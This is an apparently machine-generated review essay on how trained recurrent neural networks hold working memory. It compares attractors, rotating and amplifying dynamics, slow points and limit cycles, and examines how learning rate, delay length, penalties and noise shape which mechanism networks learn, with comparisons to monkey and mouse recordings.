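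They looked for this crossing in recordings of 438 and 625 neurons from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys remembered one of six locations over a variable delay and then moved their eyes to it. A decoder fitted late in the delay performed near chance while the stimulus was visible and improved over the first second of the delay. Decoders fitted and tested at the same moment were almost perfect throughout, so the information was present from the start, but in a different form.

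Nobody can read the connections of these circuits directly, so the researchers fitted a 20-dimensional linear network to the first second of activity and used its directions instead. The curves crossed in both monkeys, but not when the researchers shuffled the order of the time points or used activity from late in the delay, when the circuit should already have been near an attractor.

The fitted networks were also strongly non-normal. They averaged 0.83 on Henrici's index, which is zero for a normal matrix, compared with 0.69 for the random networks in the simulations. An earlier study of mouse visual cortex found about 0.3 in a task without a delay. That fits the idea that amplifying directions are less useful to a circuit when the animal needs the information immediately.

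The just-in-time networks matched the recordings best. The cue-delay networks had too stable a code at the start, and the after-go-time networks never developed a stable one. However, the monkeys received their reward for the eye movement, which corresponds most closely to the after-go-time loss. Stroud and colleagues argue that the just-in-time loss suits the prefrontal cortex better because it requires a stable code at a time separate from both the stimulus and the response, which fits the region's supposed role in cognitive flexibility. This is plausible, but it relies on an assumption about the region's role that the behaviour alone does not establish.

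The match was also incomplete. In the monkeys, the amplifying share eventually fell below chance, and the persistent share rose much more slowly than the amplifying share fell. Early in the delay, the two sets of directions together captured less than half of the difference between stimuli, which suggests that activity passed through other directions on the way. The analysis averaged over trials, so bursts on single trials could have produced some of the apparent stability late in the delay.

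Fitting a model can also introduce errors. Qian and colleagues found that a model fitted to a small part of a chain could contain a slow direction that the chain itself lacked. Stroud and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their measure still worked when they fitted linear models to the activity of nonlinear networks. But unrecorded neurons are a separate problem and could particularly affect the persistent directions.

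### Other explanations for early changes

Several other mechanisms could make a code change early and settle later. Separate groups of neurons might respond to the stimulus and during the delay, short-term synaptic changes might alter the activity, or the circuit might convert the stimulus's location into a plan for the eye movement. Stroud and colleagues found that separate groups of neurons could not account for most of the change, because the pattern shifted across the whole population. They add that none of these mechanisms specifically predicts the high amplifying share at the start, although any of them could work alongside efficient loading.

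Ritter and Chadwick (2026), in *Efficient Working Memory Maintenance via High-Dimensional Rotational Dynamics*, pose a more direct challenge because they dispute that the memory ends on an attractor. They optimised linear networks to separate stimuli after a delay despite continuous noise, while keeping activity low. They scored the networks using the best decoder for the moment of decision. Like the loss applied after the go time, this score did not require a stable code before then.

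A line attractor does badly on this test because it also accumulates noise from before and after the stimulus. An ideal memory would weight only the input that arrived with the stimulus. The optimised networks approximated this by passing the stimulus through a series of rotating patterns with different frequencies. A readout could combine the patterns so that input from the time of the stimulus added up and input from other times largely cancelled.

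In a network of two neurons, training first produced an approximate line attractor, then a feedforward network, and finally a rotation. The same solution emerged with different initial weights, ranges of delays and stimulus durations, so within linear networks it does not seem to depend on one particular set-up.

Ritter and Chadwick then examined recordings from monkeys that remembered one of eight locations for about 1.5 seconds. The activity followed curved paths much like those in their optimised networks. A model that combined feedforward loading with an attractor, based on the one by Stroud and colleagues, reproduced how the coding directions changed from early to late in the delay, but not the shape of the paths. Its activity also occupied fewer dimensions than the recorded activity.

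That comparison put the attractor account at a disadvantage. The combined model had a single feedforward connection from a fast pattern to a slow one for each of the two stimulus dimensions. It was essentially the two-variable example above, much simpler than the trained 50-unit networks. Linear networks also cannot have a separate attractor for each location, so the study did not test the type of attractor the trained networks formed. In its assessment published with the paper, the journal *eLife* called the evidence "incomplete", citing the restriction to linear networks and the limited comparison with other models.

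Cross-temporal decoding may not distinguish the two accounts, because a four-neuron rotating network in the same study also changed its code early in the delay and kept it stable afterwards. A much longer delay would be more informative. In a stable linear network with only rotating, decaying patterns, the states for different locations must eventually converge, while discrete attractors would keep them apart.

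## Learning rate, delay length and the period after the response

A loss that stops counting errors at the end of the response does not constrain what the network does afterwards. Two networks can then produce the same activity throughout the trial but behave differently once it is over. Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, described two mechanisms that differ in this way and asked which training choices lead to each. They trained about 80,000 networks, up from over 35,000 in their February 2025 preprint. They varied the learning rate and the length of the delay, which Orhan and Ma had not varied.

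### A task that steady activity cannot solve

In the simplest task, delayed activation, the network starts from a given state, receives no input, and must output 0 throughout the delay and then 1 for a short response period. Constant firing cannot solve this task, because a fixed readout needs changing activity to produce a changing output. The activity must change slowly enough that the output does not switch before the delay ends.

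In a second task, delayed cue discrimination, one of two inputs switches on for 30 ms, and the network must turn on the matching output after a fixed delay. There is no go signal, so the network has to keep time as well as remember the cue. Some units could hold the cue at a fixed point while others timed the response, but the activity of the network as a whole has to change during the delay.

The experiments therefore compare different ways of keeping activity moving. They do not test whether training leads to moving or steady activity, because the tasks already required activity to move. A need to keep time was also enough to replace fixed points with ramps or sequences in the networks of Cueva and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues.

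### The same sequence from two mechanisms

Kurtkaya and colleagues began with networks of 100 tanh units whose weight matrix had a restricted form:

W = m₁n₁ᵀ + m₂n₂ᵀ

In such a rank-2 network, the units influence one another only through two numbers, n₁ · r and n₂ · r. These two describe the network's dynamics, so a researcher can plot the whole flow of activity in two dimensions. Two dimensions are also the fewest in which activity can travel round a loop.

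They trained these networks on delayed activation with a delay of 75 ms and a response period of 10 ms. For comparison, the activity of a single unit decays over about 10 ms. The learning rate decided the outcome:

| Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | The network did not learn the task, although its gradient was almost zero |
| 0.01 | Limit cycle |
| 0.0001 | Slow-point manifold |

In the limit-cycle network, the state travelled round a loop and reached the response region, where the output is 1, just as the delay ended. In the slow-point network, the state moved slowly through one region, then sped up and reached the response region, also as the delay ended. When Kurtkaya and colleagues sorted the units by the time of their peak activity, both networks showed a sequence of activity during the trial.

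The difference appeared when the networks kept running after the trial. The limit-cycle network repeated its sequence, while the slow-point network came to rest and its units fired steadily. The loss did not count errors after the trial, so gradient descent could not favour either behaviour. Neither a recording that stopped with the response nor the sequentiality index would distinguish the two mechanisms. Kurtkaya and colleagues add that connections in the brain can reorganise quickly between the start and end of a trial. A real circuit might therefore never show how its activity would have continued.

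### A network that changed its mechanism

A network can also switch from one mechanism to the other during training. Kurtkaya and colleagues followed a rank-2 network as it learned delayed activation with a 150 ms delay, a 50 ms response and a learning rate of 0.01. They drew its flow map at three points in training, measured in epochs (passes through the training trials).

By epoch 40,000, after a sudden fall in the loss, the network had formed a line of slow points that held back its output until the delay was over. Activity then ended at a stable fixed point. By epoch 67,000 the line had bent into a curve, and by epoch 130,000 the network had a limit cycle. The loss oscillated in between and steadied once the limit cycle had formed.

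The mechanism a researcher finds may therefore depend on when training stopped, as it did in the networks of Zhou and colleagues. This example is a single network, so it does not show how often such changes happen. Kurtkaya and colleagues attribute the change to the learning rate, which was close to the highest at which a network can keep a slow-point solution for a delay of this kind. Their argument comes from two models with one trainable parameter each.

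### Two models with one parameter

The model for slow points is

x′ = x² + r

Here x is the state, r is the number that training adjusts, and time is in units of a network unit's time constant. If r is negative, the model has two fixed points, at √−r and −√−r. They approach each other as r rises and vanish when it passes 0. When r is just above 0, the model has no fixed points, but x still moves slowly near where they met, because its speed there is only r. Sussillo and Barak called this kind of remnant a ghost.

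A state that starts far below zero takes time π/√r to pass the ghost and escape upwards. The model starts at x = 0, halfway through, so it takes half as long, π/(2√r). Its output is 0 until x escapes and 1 afterwards, so a delay of T requires r = π²/(4T²).

The model for limit cycles is

x = sin(2πrt)

Now r is the number of turns per unit of time. The output is 0 while x is positive and 1 while x is negative, so it switches after half a turn, at time 1/(2r). A delay of T therefore requires r = 1/(2T).

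In both models, the loss is the share of the delay during which the output is already 1, plus the share of the response period during which it is still 0. If r is a little too large, the output switches early, and if r is a little too small, it switches late. In either case the gradient points back towards the right value. But if r is so small that the switch would come after the trial ends, the output is 0 throughout. The loss is then 1, and a slight change in r doesn't alter it, so the gradient is exactly zero.

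*Ghost mechanism* (Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the slow-point model first, calls this flat region a no-learning zone. Training can fall into it even from a nearly perfect solution. In these models the loss has a sharp corner at the best value of r, and the slope stays steep right up to it. The updates therefore don't shrink as they would near an ordinary minimum, where the slope falls to zero. Each update overshoots, and r jumps back and forth across the corner. If one jump from just above the best value reaches the flat region, learning ends.

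The critical learning rate is therefore the distance from the best r to the flat region, divided by the slope just above the best r. For delays much longer than the response period T_resp, the calculation gives:

| | Slow-point model | Limit-cycle model |
|---|---|---|
| Best r | π²/(4T²) | 1/(2T) |
| Edge of the flat region | π²/(4(T + T_resp)²) | 1/(2(T + T_resp)) |
| Distance between them | about π²T_resp/(2T³) | about T_resp/(2T²) |
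| Slope just above the best r | 2T²/π² | 2T |
| Critical learning rate | about π⁴T_resp/(4T⁵) | about T_resp/(4T³) |

If the response period is as long as the delay, the critical rates fall less steeply, as 1/T⁴ for slow points and 1/T² for limit cycles. Kurtkaya and colleagues therefore predict an exponent between 4 and 5 for slow points and between 2 and 3 for limit cycles.

The limit-cycle column is easy to check with numbers. Suppose the response lasts 5 units of time. For a delay of 100, the distance to the flat region is

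1/200 − 1/210 ≈ 0.00024

For a delay of 1,000, it is

1/2,000 − 1/2,010 ≈ 0.0000025

When the delay is ten times as long, the margin for error is about a hundredth as large and the slope is ten times as steep, so the critical learning rate falls almost a thousandfold. In the slow-point model, the same increase in delay lowers it more than 90,000-fold.

This suggests three ranges of learning rate for a long delay. At low rates, training can reach either a slow-point solution or a limit cycle. At intermediate rates, updates push the network out of any slow-point solution but not out of a limit cycle, and at high rates they push it out of both. The network that changed its mechanism would have been near the border between the low and intermediate ranges. These ranges would determine which solutions training can keep, but not which one a network learns when both are possible.

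### How much the exponents depend on the parameter

The two exponents differ because r enters the two equations differently. The delay depends on 1/√r in the slow-point model and on 1/r in the limit-cycle model. Writing the slow-point model as x′ = x² + s² and training s instead would make the delay π/(2s), and the same calculation would give a critical learning rate of about π²T_resp/(4T³). The exponent would then be 3, as in the limit-cycle model, even though x would move exactly as before.

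Dinc and colleagues showed that in a rank-one network, whose dynamics depend on a single number, a small change in the weights changes r in proportion. Ordinary training of the weights therefore acts on r, not on its square root, which is a reason to prefer r. The limit-cycle model is less well justified, because Kurtkaya and colleagues chose it as one of the simplest systems with a loop and did not derive its parameter from the weights of a network.

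The height of each boundary is more arbitrary than its steepness. The table's two formulas for long delays cross at a delay of π², or about ten time constants, and at shorter delays the slow-point model tolerates the higher learning rate. But if training adjusted 2πr instead of r in the limit-cycle model, which would only change the units of rotation speed, the model's critical learning rate would be about 39 times as high and the crossing would move.

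### Ghosts in trained networks

Dinc and colleagues first tested the slow-point model by simulating it with a delay of 100. Learning broke down at the learning rate the theory predicted. At about a ninth of that rate, the loss barely moved for roughly 1,500 updates, then dropped abruptly as r approached its best value. The drop came when the model became slow enough to delay its output, and no fixed point appeared or vanished.

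A rank-one network of 100 units learned delayed activation much as the model did, with a sudden drop in the loss followed by oscillations. It then escaped the oscillations and improved further by sharpening the curve of its speed around the ghost, which the model could not do because the curvature in x² + r is fixed. When Dinc and colleagues raised the learning rate, the network gained a pair of fixed points that blocked the way to the response, and its gradient fell almost to zero.

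Networks with less restricted weights got stuck less often. Dinc and colleagues trained networks of ranks from 1 to 100, and at a high learning rate the few that still learned had a rank of at least 10, even though rank 1 is enough to solve the task. Making the output less confident also helped. If the output rises gradually instead of jumping from 0 to 1, changing the weights still affects the loss, so the network can leave the no-learning zone.

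When the task required remembering a cue, both slow points and attractors appeared. In a rank-2 network trained to discriminate two cues across a 50 ms delay, two attractors, one for each response, formed at the first sudden drop in the loss. The network could then tell the cues apart, but it responded too early. At the next drop, it formed two ghosts, one for each cue, which held the activity back until the response was due. A network without the rank restriction used a ghost for only one cue. For the other, its activity followed a curved path that delayed the response.

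Slow points can also lie on or near a loop. Dinc and colleagues found ghosts around an oscillation in a rank-2 network that compared two cues. In 2020, Ichikawa and Kaneko had similarly seen activity in their trained network slow as it passed a set of slow points on the way to its limit cycle. Slow points may therefore account for much of the delay in a network that ends on a loop, and both labels can sometimes apply to the same network.

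### The map of delays and learning rates

For the main experiment, Kurtkaya and colleagues trained networks of 100 units on delayed cue discrimination, with no restriction on the weights. The delay ranged from 0 to 400 ms in steps of 20 ms, and the learning rate from 0.001 to about 0.3. The response lasted 50 ms. They trained for more epochs at lower learning rates, from 1,000 at a rate of 0.1 to 30,000 at 0.001, because small updates take longer to add up.

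They counted a network as successful if its responses were accurate and clearly separated over the last tenth of training. To classify its mechanism, they ran the network past the end of the trial, extracted the two patterns that accounted for most of its activity, and computed a frequency spectrum from them. They called the mechanism a slow-point manifold if at least half of the power lay at low frequencies, and a limit cycle if less than half did.

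The results fell into the three regions expected from the models. With short delays and low learning rates, both slow points and limit cycles appeared. With longer delays or higher rates, only limit cycles appeared, and beyond that range the networks failed to learn. The highest learning rate at which networks could learn fell with delay as a power law with an exponent of 2.72 ± 0.07, inside the predicted range of 2 to 3. The highest rate at which slow points appeared fell with an exponent of 4.05 ± 0.10, inside the predicted range of 4 to 5. Doubling the delay therefore divided the first limit by about 6.6 and the second by about 17.

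Where the exponents fall within their two ranges also fits the theory. Slow points became rare at delays above 100 ms, so their exponent comes mostly from delays not much longer than the 50 ms response, where the theory predicts a value near 4. Limit cycles still appeared at much longer delays, where the theory predicts a value near 3.

The learning rate and the delay change the odds of each outcome, but the borders between the regions are gradual, and near them the random seed also matters. With a delay of 180 ms and a learning rate of 0.1, one network learned a limit cycle and another that differed only in its seed failed. At the same delay, a network with a learning rate of 0.01 learned a slow-point solution.

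When Kurtkaya and colleagues doubled the units' time constant to 20 ms and the range of delays to 800 ms, they got a similar map, so the mechanism seems to depend on the delay's length relative to the time constant. In a separate experiment, they removed the delay and varied the length of the response instead. The critical learning rate then fell with an exponent of only 0.38, so long trials alone do not explain the steep decline.

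In that second control, the network responded immediately, so it didn't have to remember the cue across a delay or time its response. Adding a go signal to the original task would separate these two demands, because the network would still have to remember the cue but could wait at a fixed point until the signal arrived. If the steep decline disappeared, timing would be its main cause.

### A short wait after the response

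The tasks described so far ended with the response. Kurtkaya and colleagues also tried a version in which the network, after responding, had to return its output to 0 and keep it there briefly before the trial ended. Many animal experiments have no such period, because the reward or punishment arrives as soon as the animal responds.

In rank-2 networks trained on delayed activation, adding a wait of only 30 ms changed the solution that networks usually learned. Networks trained without the wait learned slow points at shorter delays and limit cycles at longer ones, while those trained with it mostly learned limit cycles at all delays. The comparison covered 1,600 networks, 100 for each combination of delay and task version, all trained with a learning rate of 0.005. Networks performed similarly on both versions.

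The reason is easiest to see in the slow-point model, where x can only rise, so it crosses into the response region once and never leaves. A loop needs no extra mechanism to leave that region. If the delay is 30 ms, the response 10 ms and the wait 30 ms, a 70 ms loop that keeps the output on for 10 ms of each cycle meets every requirement. It will respond again every 70 ms after the trial, but the loss does not include those errors.

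In a network with two or more dimensions, activity could instead pass through the response region and come to rest on the far side, where the output is 0. Training rarely found this solution, even though it would be better for an animal that should respond only once. Training might find it more often if the wait were much longer than the delay, because a loop would have to stay quiet for all that time, whereas a resting state needs nothing extra. Kurtkaya and colleagues tested waits of 30 and 50 ms, which are too short to show whether this happens.

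In the unrestricted networks, adding a 50 ms wait removed all slow-point solutions from the map. The limit for learning fell as the delay grew, following a power law with an exponent of 2.65 ± 0.23, close to the 2.72 for the task without a wait. The wait therefore changed the mechanism without clearly changing how hard the task was to learn.

In the preprint, Kurtkaya and colleagues reported exponents of about 2.40 without the wait and 1.57 with it. The 1.57 is below the predicted range of 2 to 3, and they took it as a sign that the wait made training more efficient. The difference between the two exponents nearly disappears in the published version. The later estimates rest on more networks, but the shift from 1.57 to 2.65 is several times the published margin of error. That margin measures how well a line fits one set of results, and it does not include variation from choosing different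 networks or estimating the longest learnable delay in another way.

### Where the models and the networks differ

The models predict how steeply the critical learning rate falls, but not its value. For a delay of 180 ms, a response of 50 ms and a time constant of 10 ms, the limit-cycle model gives a critical rate of about 0.00017. The network that learned a limit cycle at this delay was trained at a rate of 0.1, roughly 600 times as high. A network with thousands of weights can correct an overshoot in many more ways than a model with one parameter. The networks were also trained with momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, whereas the models assume plain gradient descent. Kurtkaya and colleagues warn against reading too much into the models and note that larger networks may use other mechanisms, including the kind of passing activity that Ichikawa and Kaneko described.

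Kurtkaya and colleagues' classification could miss such mechanisms because it sorts networks by whether they keep oscillating after the trial. A long chain that carried the cue to the response and then fell silent would not be oscillating, so it could count as a slow-point manifold. So could a network that held the cue at a fixed point while other units kept time. Searching all the trained networks for fixed and slow points, and disturbing them to see whether they return to their path, would show how many fit the label. The networks are public, so other researchers can do this.

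All the networks in the sweep had tanh units, whereas Orhan and Ma's main results came from rectified-linear ones. Tanh units suit limit cycles well because their activity can swing between positive and negative, and its bounds keep the swings from growing. The sweep does not test whether rectified-linear networks behave the same way. They might still show a steep decline in the critical learning rate, since the argument for that decline concerns the timing of the output, but the share of limit cycles could be different.

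The noise was also very weak. Kurtkaya and colleagues added random numbers of typical size 0.001 to each unit's input, while the activity could range from −1 to 1. The two models suggest that stronger noise would affect the two mechanisms differently. In the slow-point model, a push of size √r at the start halves the delay. That push is about 0.16 for a delay of 10 time constants and 0.04 for a delay of 40. In the limit-cycle model, a push of a quarter turn halves the delay, however long it is. Noise too weak to disrupt a slow-point network's timing at a short delay might therefore disrupt it at a long one, which would give limit cycles a second advantage, unrelated to the learning rate.

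## Penalties on weights and activity, and noise during training

Noise affects how well each mechanism holds a memory, as well as disrupting the timing of a response, and penalties affect how much each mechanism adds to the loss. A line attractor needs few weights but keeps units active for the whole delay. A chain whose activity grows as it travels can stay almost silent until the response, but it needs many strong weights. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, analysed weights, activity and noise together and found that small weights, low activity and robustness to noise generally conflict.

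### Weight penalties

A weight penalty of β times the sum of the squared weights makes each update also shrink every weight by the same small fraction, including the feedback weights that an attractor needs.

Suppose a single linear unit feeds itself with weight w, starts at 1 and should still be at 1 after 100 steps. The loss is (w¹⁰⁰ − 1)² + βw², and its two terms push w in opposite directions. With β = 0.01, the slopes are:

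| w | Upward push from the error | Downward push from the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.006 | 0.018 |
| 0.98 | 23 | 0.020 |

When w starts at 0.90, the error signal shrinks so much over the delay that the penalty is three times as strong, and training drives w towards 0. When w starts at 0.98, the error signal is far stronger, and w settles so close to 1 that the unit loses only 0.01% of its activity over the delay. The same penalty can therefore stop a network from learning an attractor or barely affect the one it learns, depending on the initial weights.

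In a tanh unit, weaker feedback also brings the stored values closer together. The two attractors lie near ±0.96 when w is 2, ±0.50 when w is 1.1, and ±0.17 when w is 1.01. At w = 1 they merge at 0, and the unit can no longer hold a memory.

If the error term outweighs the weight penalty enough for the network to learn to remember, the penalty favours whichever mechanism needs the smallest weights overall. One unit can hold a value for 100 steps through a single connection to itself with a weight of 1. A chain that carries a pulse from step 1 to step 100 needs 99 such weights, so its penalty is 99 times as large.

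The penalty also discourages fast oscillation in continuous-time networks. For two linear units to rotate at ω radians per time constant without decaying, the sum of their squared weights must be 2 + 2ω². One turn every 10 time constants requires a sum of 2.8, and one turn every 2 requires 21.7. A slow loop that could time a long delay therefore adds little to the penalty. In the step-by-step update rule, where units have no decay of their own, the sum is 2 at any rotation speed.

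These differences may not decide the outcome when the penalty is small. In Orhan and Ma's main experiment, the weight penalty had only a tiny effect on how sequential the activity became.

In 2015, Sussillo and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the muscle activity of reaching monkeys. The networks' activity resembled recordings from the monkeys' motor cortex only when penalties during training favoured simple solutions.

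### Activity penalties

Under a penalty on squared activity, a unit that stays at 1 for 100 steps adds 100 to the penalty. Replacing it with a chain of 100 units adds the same amount if every weight is 1, because one unit is still fully active at each step. Sequential activity therefore does not necessarily incur a smaller penalty than persistent activity.

The activity penalty is smaller if the pulse starts small and grows. With weights of 1.1, a pulse that reaches 1 after 100 steps can start at about 0.00007, and its squared activity adds up to only 5.8. The network is nearly silent for most of the delay and becomes active just before the response.

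A network can also reduce the penalty without changing its mechanism. In a linear network, halving the activity and doubling the readout weights divides the penalty by four without changing the output. Qian and Pehlevan prevented this by fixing the overall size of the readout weights. In a tanh unit, lowering w from 2 to 1.01 reduces the penalty per step from 0.92 to 0.03. Both attractors remain, but they are so close together that modest noise can push the state from one to the other.

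Short-term synaptic plasticity, in which recent firing temporarily strengthens or weakens connections, lets a network hold a memory with hardly any activity. In *Circuit mechanisms for the maintenance and manipulation of information in working memory*, Masse, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained networks with this plasticity on several memory tasks and found that the plasticity could hold a memory if the delay was short enough. For example, if a synaptic change fades with a time constant of 1.5 seconds, about half of it remains after one second but only 14% after three.

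The loss used to train these networks also included an activity penalty. Such a penalty rises with firing but not with changes in synapses, so it favours storing the memory silently in the synapses whenever they can hold it for long enough. The amount of persistent activity in these networks may therefore reflect the penalty as well as the task.

Persistent activity returned when the network had to manipulate the memory, for example by rotating a remembered direction. Masse and colleagues found that the more manipulation a task required, the more persistent activity the network developed. A likely reason is that a change in a synapse affects other units only when the sending unit fires, so a network cannot easily transform a memory while its units are silent.

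Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity*, found that networks could keep a memory despite distractors both with and without short-term synaptic plasticity.

### Noise in the input and noise in the units

Input noise reaches the network through the input weights, along with the stimulus. Internal noise enters the units directly at every step, even when there is no input.

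Noise in the stimulus can give the network the wrong value to remember. A line attractor then preserves the error, and a network with discrete attractors may settle into the wrong one, as happened in Ghazizadeh and Ching's direct fixed-point networks. Internal noise adds new errors throughout the delay. Input noise can do this too if the input stays noisy after the stimulus, but it can push activity only in the directions set by the input weights.

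Suppose internal noise has a typical size of 0.05 at each step. After 100 steps, a value drifting along a line attractor has a spread of

0.05 × √100 = 0.5

Around a fixed point where 90% of a disturbance remains after each step, the spread levels off at

0.05 / √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.11

Doubling the delay raises the spread on the line attractor to 0.71 but leaves the spread around the fixed point at 0.11. Internal noise therefore favours discrete fixed points when the memory has only a few possible values. For a graded memory, discrete fixed points limit drift but shift responses towards the nearest point, as in the networks that Ye and colleagues trained on common colours.

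*Neural Mechanisms of Working Memory Accuracy Revealed by Recurrent Neural Networks* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports drift in trained networks. The networks typically had 256 softplus units with internal noise. They had to remember a location and, after a delay, indicate it with a simulated eye movement. They also learned related tasks, including one with a distractor.

Many units developed persistent activity. Units tended to fire more during the last second of the delay when the response deviated towards their preferred location. Constantinidis, who took part in this study, had pointed to a similar relationship in monkeys. Xie and colleagues concluded that the drift caused the networks' errors.

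The inputs were also noisy, so the correlation late in the delay is not enough to distinguish drift from an error in loading the stimulus. Measuring the spread of the stored location early and late in the delay would help, because drift grows with time but a loading error may not.

The steady activity probably came from the delay schedule as well as the internal noise. Xie and colleagues trained some networks with delays of 0 to 3 seconds, and they note that networks trained with a fixed delay tend instead to have activity that peaks at a particular time.

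### Amplifying a memory

A network can protect a graded memory from noise by amplifying the memory. Suppose the linear unit starts at 1 and receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 at each step. The signal-to-noise power ratio is the squared signal divided by the variance of the noise. After 100 steps, this ratio is 1/0.25 = 4 with w = 1 and about 84 with w = 1.1. The larger weight helps because the signal is amplified at every step, while noise that arrives later is amplified for fewer steps. Most of the error then comes from noise in the first few steps.

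But the same gain multiplies the activity by nearly 14,000. The squared activity at the last step alone would be about 190 million, so even a weak activity penalty would rule out this solution. In a single linear unit, unlike in a chain, the activity would also keep growing after the response.

Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky studied this kind of memory in *Memory traces in dynamical systems* (2008) and introduced J(k), which measures how much a network's state retains about an earlier signal. As Qian and Pehlevan describe the result, non-normal connections that amplify activity can be optimal for a long memory if the input weights suit them. Both the signal and the noise grow, but memory depends on the ratio between them.

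The same gain has a different effect in a saturating unit. With f = tanh and w = 1.1, activity settles near 0.50 or −0.50, depending on the sign of the stimulus. The unit loses the graded value but usually keeps the sign for 100 steps, because noise of 0.05 per step produces a spread of only about 0.09 around either value. Noise alone therefore does not determine the mechanism, since the two units have the same feedback weight and noise, but one amplifies a graded signal and the other has two discrete attractors.

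Amplification also stops helping if the activity has to stay small. The chain that starts at 0.00007 and ends at 1 satisfies an activity penalty very well, but its memory is useless because noise of 0.05 per step would grow to a spread of about 1,500 by the response.

### The trade-off between activity and noise

Qian and Pehlevan derived an exact limit on this trade-off for linear networks. Their network follows the continuous-time update rule without an offset, and f leaves its input unchanged. Its state is x, and time is in units of the units' time constant. The network receives a brief pulse of size z, and its output y = c · x must equal z after a delay T. The output can take any value at other times. The readout weights c have a total length of 1. Three costs describe each solution:

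| Cost | Definition |
|---|---|
| Activity, E_x | ∫ \|x(t)\|² dt from the pulse onwards, for a pulse of size 1 |
| Weights, E_W | Sum of the squared recurrent and input weights |
| Noise sensitivity, E_q | ∫ \|q(t)\|² dt, where q(t) lists how much a small push to each unit changes the output a time t later |

If internal noise has strength σ, the variance it adds to the output at the response is at most σ²E_q.

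The limit follows from how the final output depends on the activity at any earlier moment. Multiplying each unit's current activity by its effect on the final output, then adding the results, gives the final output itself. For a pulse of size 1, this means

q(T − t) · x(t) = 1

at every moment t in the delay. If the activity is small, its effect on the output must be large, and noise then has a large effect too. Integrating over the delay and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a dot product by the lengths of its two vectors, gives

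E_x E_q ≥ T²

For a delay of 10 time constants, a linear network with an activity penalty of 1 must have a noise sensitivity of at least 100, whatever its weights.

### Solutions with small weights or little activity

Qian and Pehlevan looked for the weights that minimise E_x + λE_W while solving the task. The larger λ is, the more important small weights are relative to low activity.

When only the weights are penalized and the delay is at least one time constant, the best stable network approaches a line attractor. Its input, readout and recurrent feedback all use the same direction, and its eigenvalue approaches 1 from below. In that limit the penalty is 2, half from the recurrent weights and half from the input weights. Weaker feedback would reduce the recurrent part slightly, but the input weights would have to be larger to make up for the decay. For a delay of 10 time constants and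 an eigenvalue of 0.9, the total penalty would rise to about 8.2.

When only activity matters, the best solution is a brief burst around the time of the response. Here is how several constructions compare, with values for a delay of 10 and a network of N = 50 units:

| Network | Activity cost | Value |
|---|---|---|
| One direction with the best rate of decay | eT | 27 |
| Chain with very large gain | About πT/N | 0.63 |
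| Rotating patterns, stretched along the readout | About 2.3T/N | 0.46 |
| Lower limit for any network | T/N | 0.20 |

The rotating patterns turn at different speeds and line up when the network responds. Stretching the activity along the readout direction makes the connections non-normal, so the network can keep its activity low at other times. Without the stretch, the penalty is again eT, however many units the network has. An activity penalty favours brief amplification, which a network can produce with either a chain or rotations.

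These limiting networks need enormous weights, so Qian and Pehlevan also considered chains under both penalties. In a chain of m units, the activity penalty falls as T/m while the weight penalty rises as m³/T². The best length balances the two and is proportional to λ^(−1/4) T^(3/4), where λ is the strength of the weight penalty, so making λ 16 times smaller would double the length of the chain. Qian and Pehlevan caution that other types of network would probably give different exponents.

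When they optimised all the weights of linear networks of 30 or 50 units by computer, lower values of λ again gave more complex connections. The solutions resembled amplifying chains, but with some feedback between their links.

Recordings of activity would not reveal this complexity. A few directions were enough to describe most of the activity for every value of λ, because the strongest activity occurred along the readout, at the end of the chain. Yet a small push along a quieter direction could change the output much more. In the 100-step chain described earlier, adding 0.0001 to the activity at the start would more than double the final output. A researcher who discarded directions with little activity as noise could therefore remove the ones that matter most to the memory.

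Even without an explicit penalty, training favors some of these solutions over others. Qian and Pehlevan showed that gradient descent from small initial weights also aligns the input, recurrent and readout weights along one direction. But for delays longer than two time constants, the recurrent feedback grows past 1 unless the training procedure limits it. At a delay of 10 time constants, their equations give a recurrent eigenvalue of about 1.15. The output is correct at the response time but would be more than four times too large 10 time constants later.

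This is another consequence of a loss that doesn't count errors after the response. Saturating units would stop the growth, and feedback slightly above 1 could then produce discrete attractors, as it does in the single tanh unit.

### Adding a penalty on noise sensitivity

Qian and Pehlevan next added γE_q to the quantity they minimised. If the weight penalty is negligible, the best solutions come close to the limit E_x E_q = T². The activity penalty E_x is then about √γ T, and the size of the activity during the delay is about γ^(1/4), or 0.32 when γ = 0.01. Without the γE_q term, the activity could stay near zero until just before the response.

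As λ fell, the weights grew more complex and the activity spread over more directions. A penalty on noise sensitivity can therefore keep the changing activity large enough that noise does not overwhelm it, rather than pushing the network back to a line attractor.

Qian and Pehlevan tested nonlinear networks by training 80 tanh units to output +1 or −1 during a short response period after the delay. When the weight penalty was relatively strong, the networks stored the two memories at separate stable fixed points. Below a critical value of λ, these fixed points disappeared, and activity followed a changing path and became strong only during the response period.

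Changing the balance between the two penalties was enough to replace an attractor with changing activity, since the task, the delay and the period in which errors counted stayed the same. Networks with less activity made larger errors when the researchers added internal noise. The exact limit E_x E_q ≥ T² does not hold for nonlinear networks, but their sensitivity to noise was still roughly inversely proportional to activity.

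These experiments used a fixed delay. With a variable delay, a burst timed for one response would come too early or too late on other trials, so an activity penalty might have less influence on the mechanism. Qian and Pehlevan formulated a general version of the problem with variable delays, but solved it only for a fixed delay.

### A model of mouse motor cortex

Qian and Pehlevan also compared their networks with the anterior lateral motor cortex, a region involved in planning movements. In mice performing a memory task, a few directions of neural activity account for most of the difference between left and right trials, yet small changes in other directions can strongly influence the animal's choice. Linear networks with a low activity penalty showed the same mismatch.

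They trained 420 networks of 128 units, 20 for each combination of seven penalty settings and three levels of internal noise. Each network received a left or right cue, then a 1.2-second delay and a go signal. Its output had to follow a single number, calculated from the mouse recordings, that measured how strongly the activity favoured left or right at each moment. Training used only the errors up to just after the go signal, so the rest of the response served as a test.

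The networks predicted the response best at intermediate values of λ. With a strong activity penalty, the output faded too quickly, and with a strong weight penalty it did not fade at all. As the activity penalty increased, perturbations along directions with little activity became more likely to switch the choice, as they do in mice.

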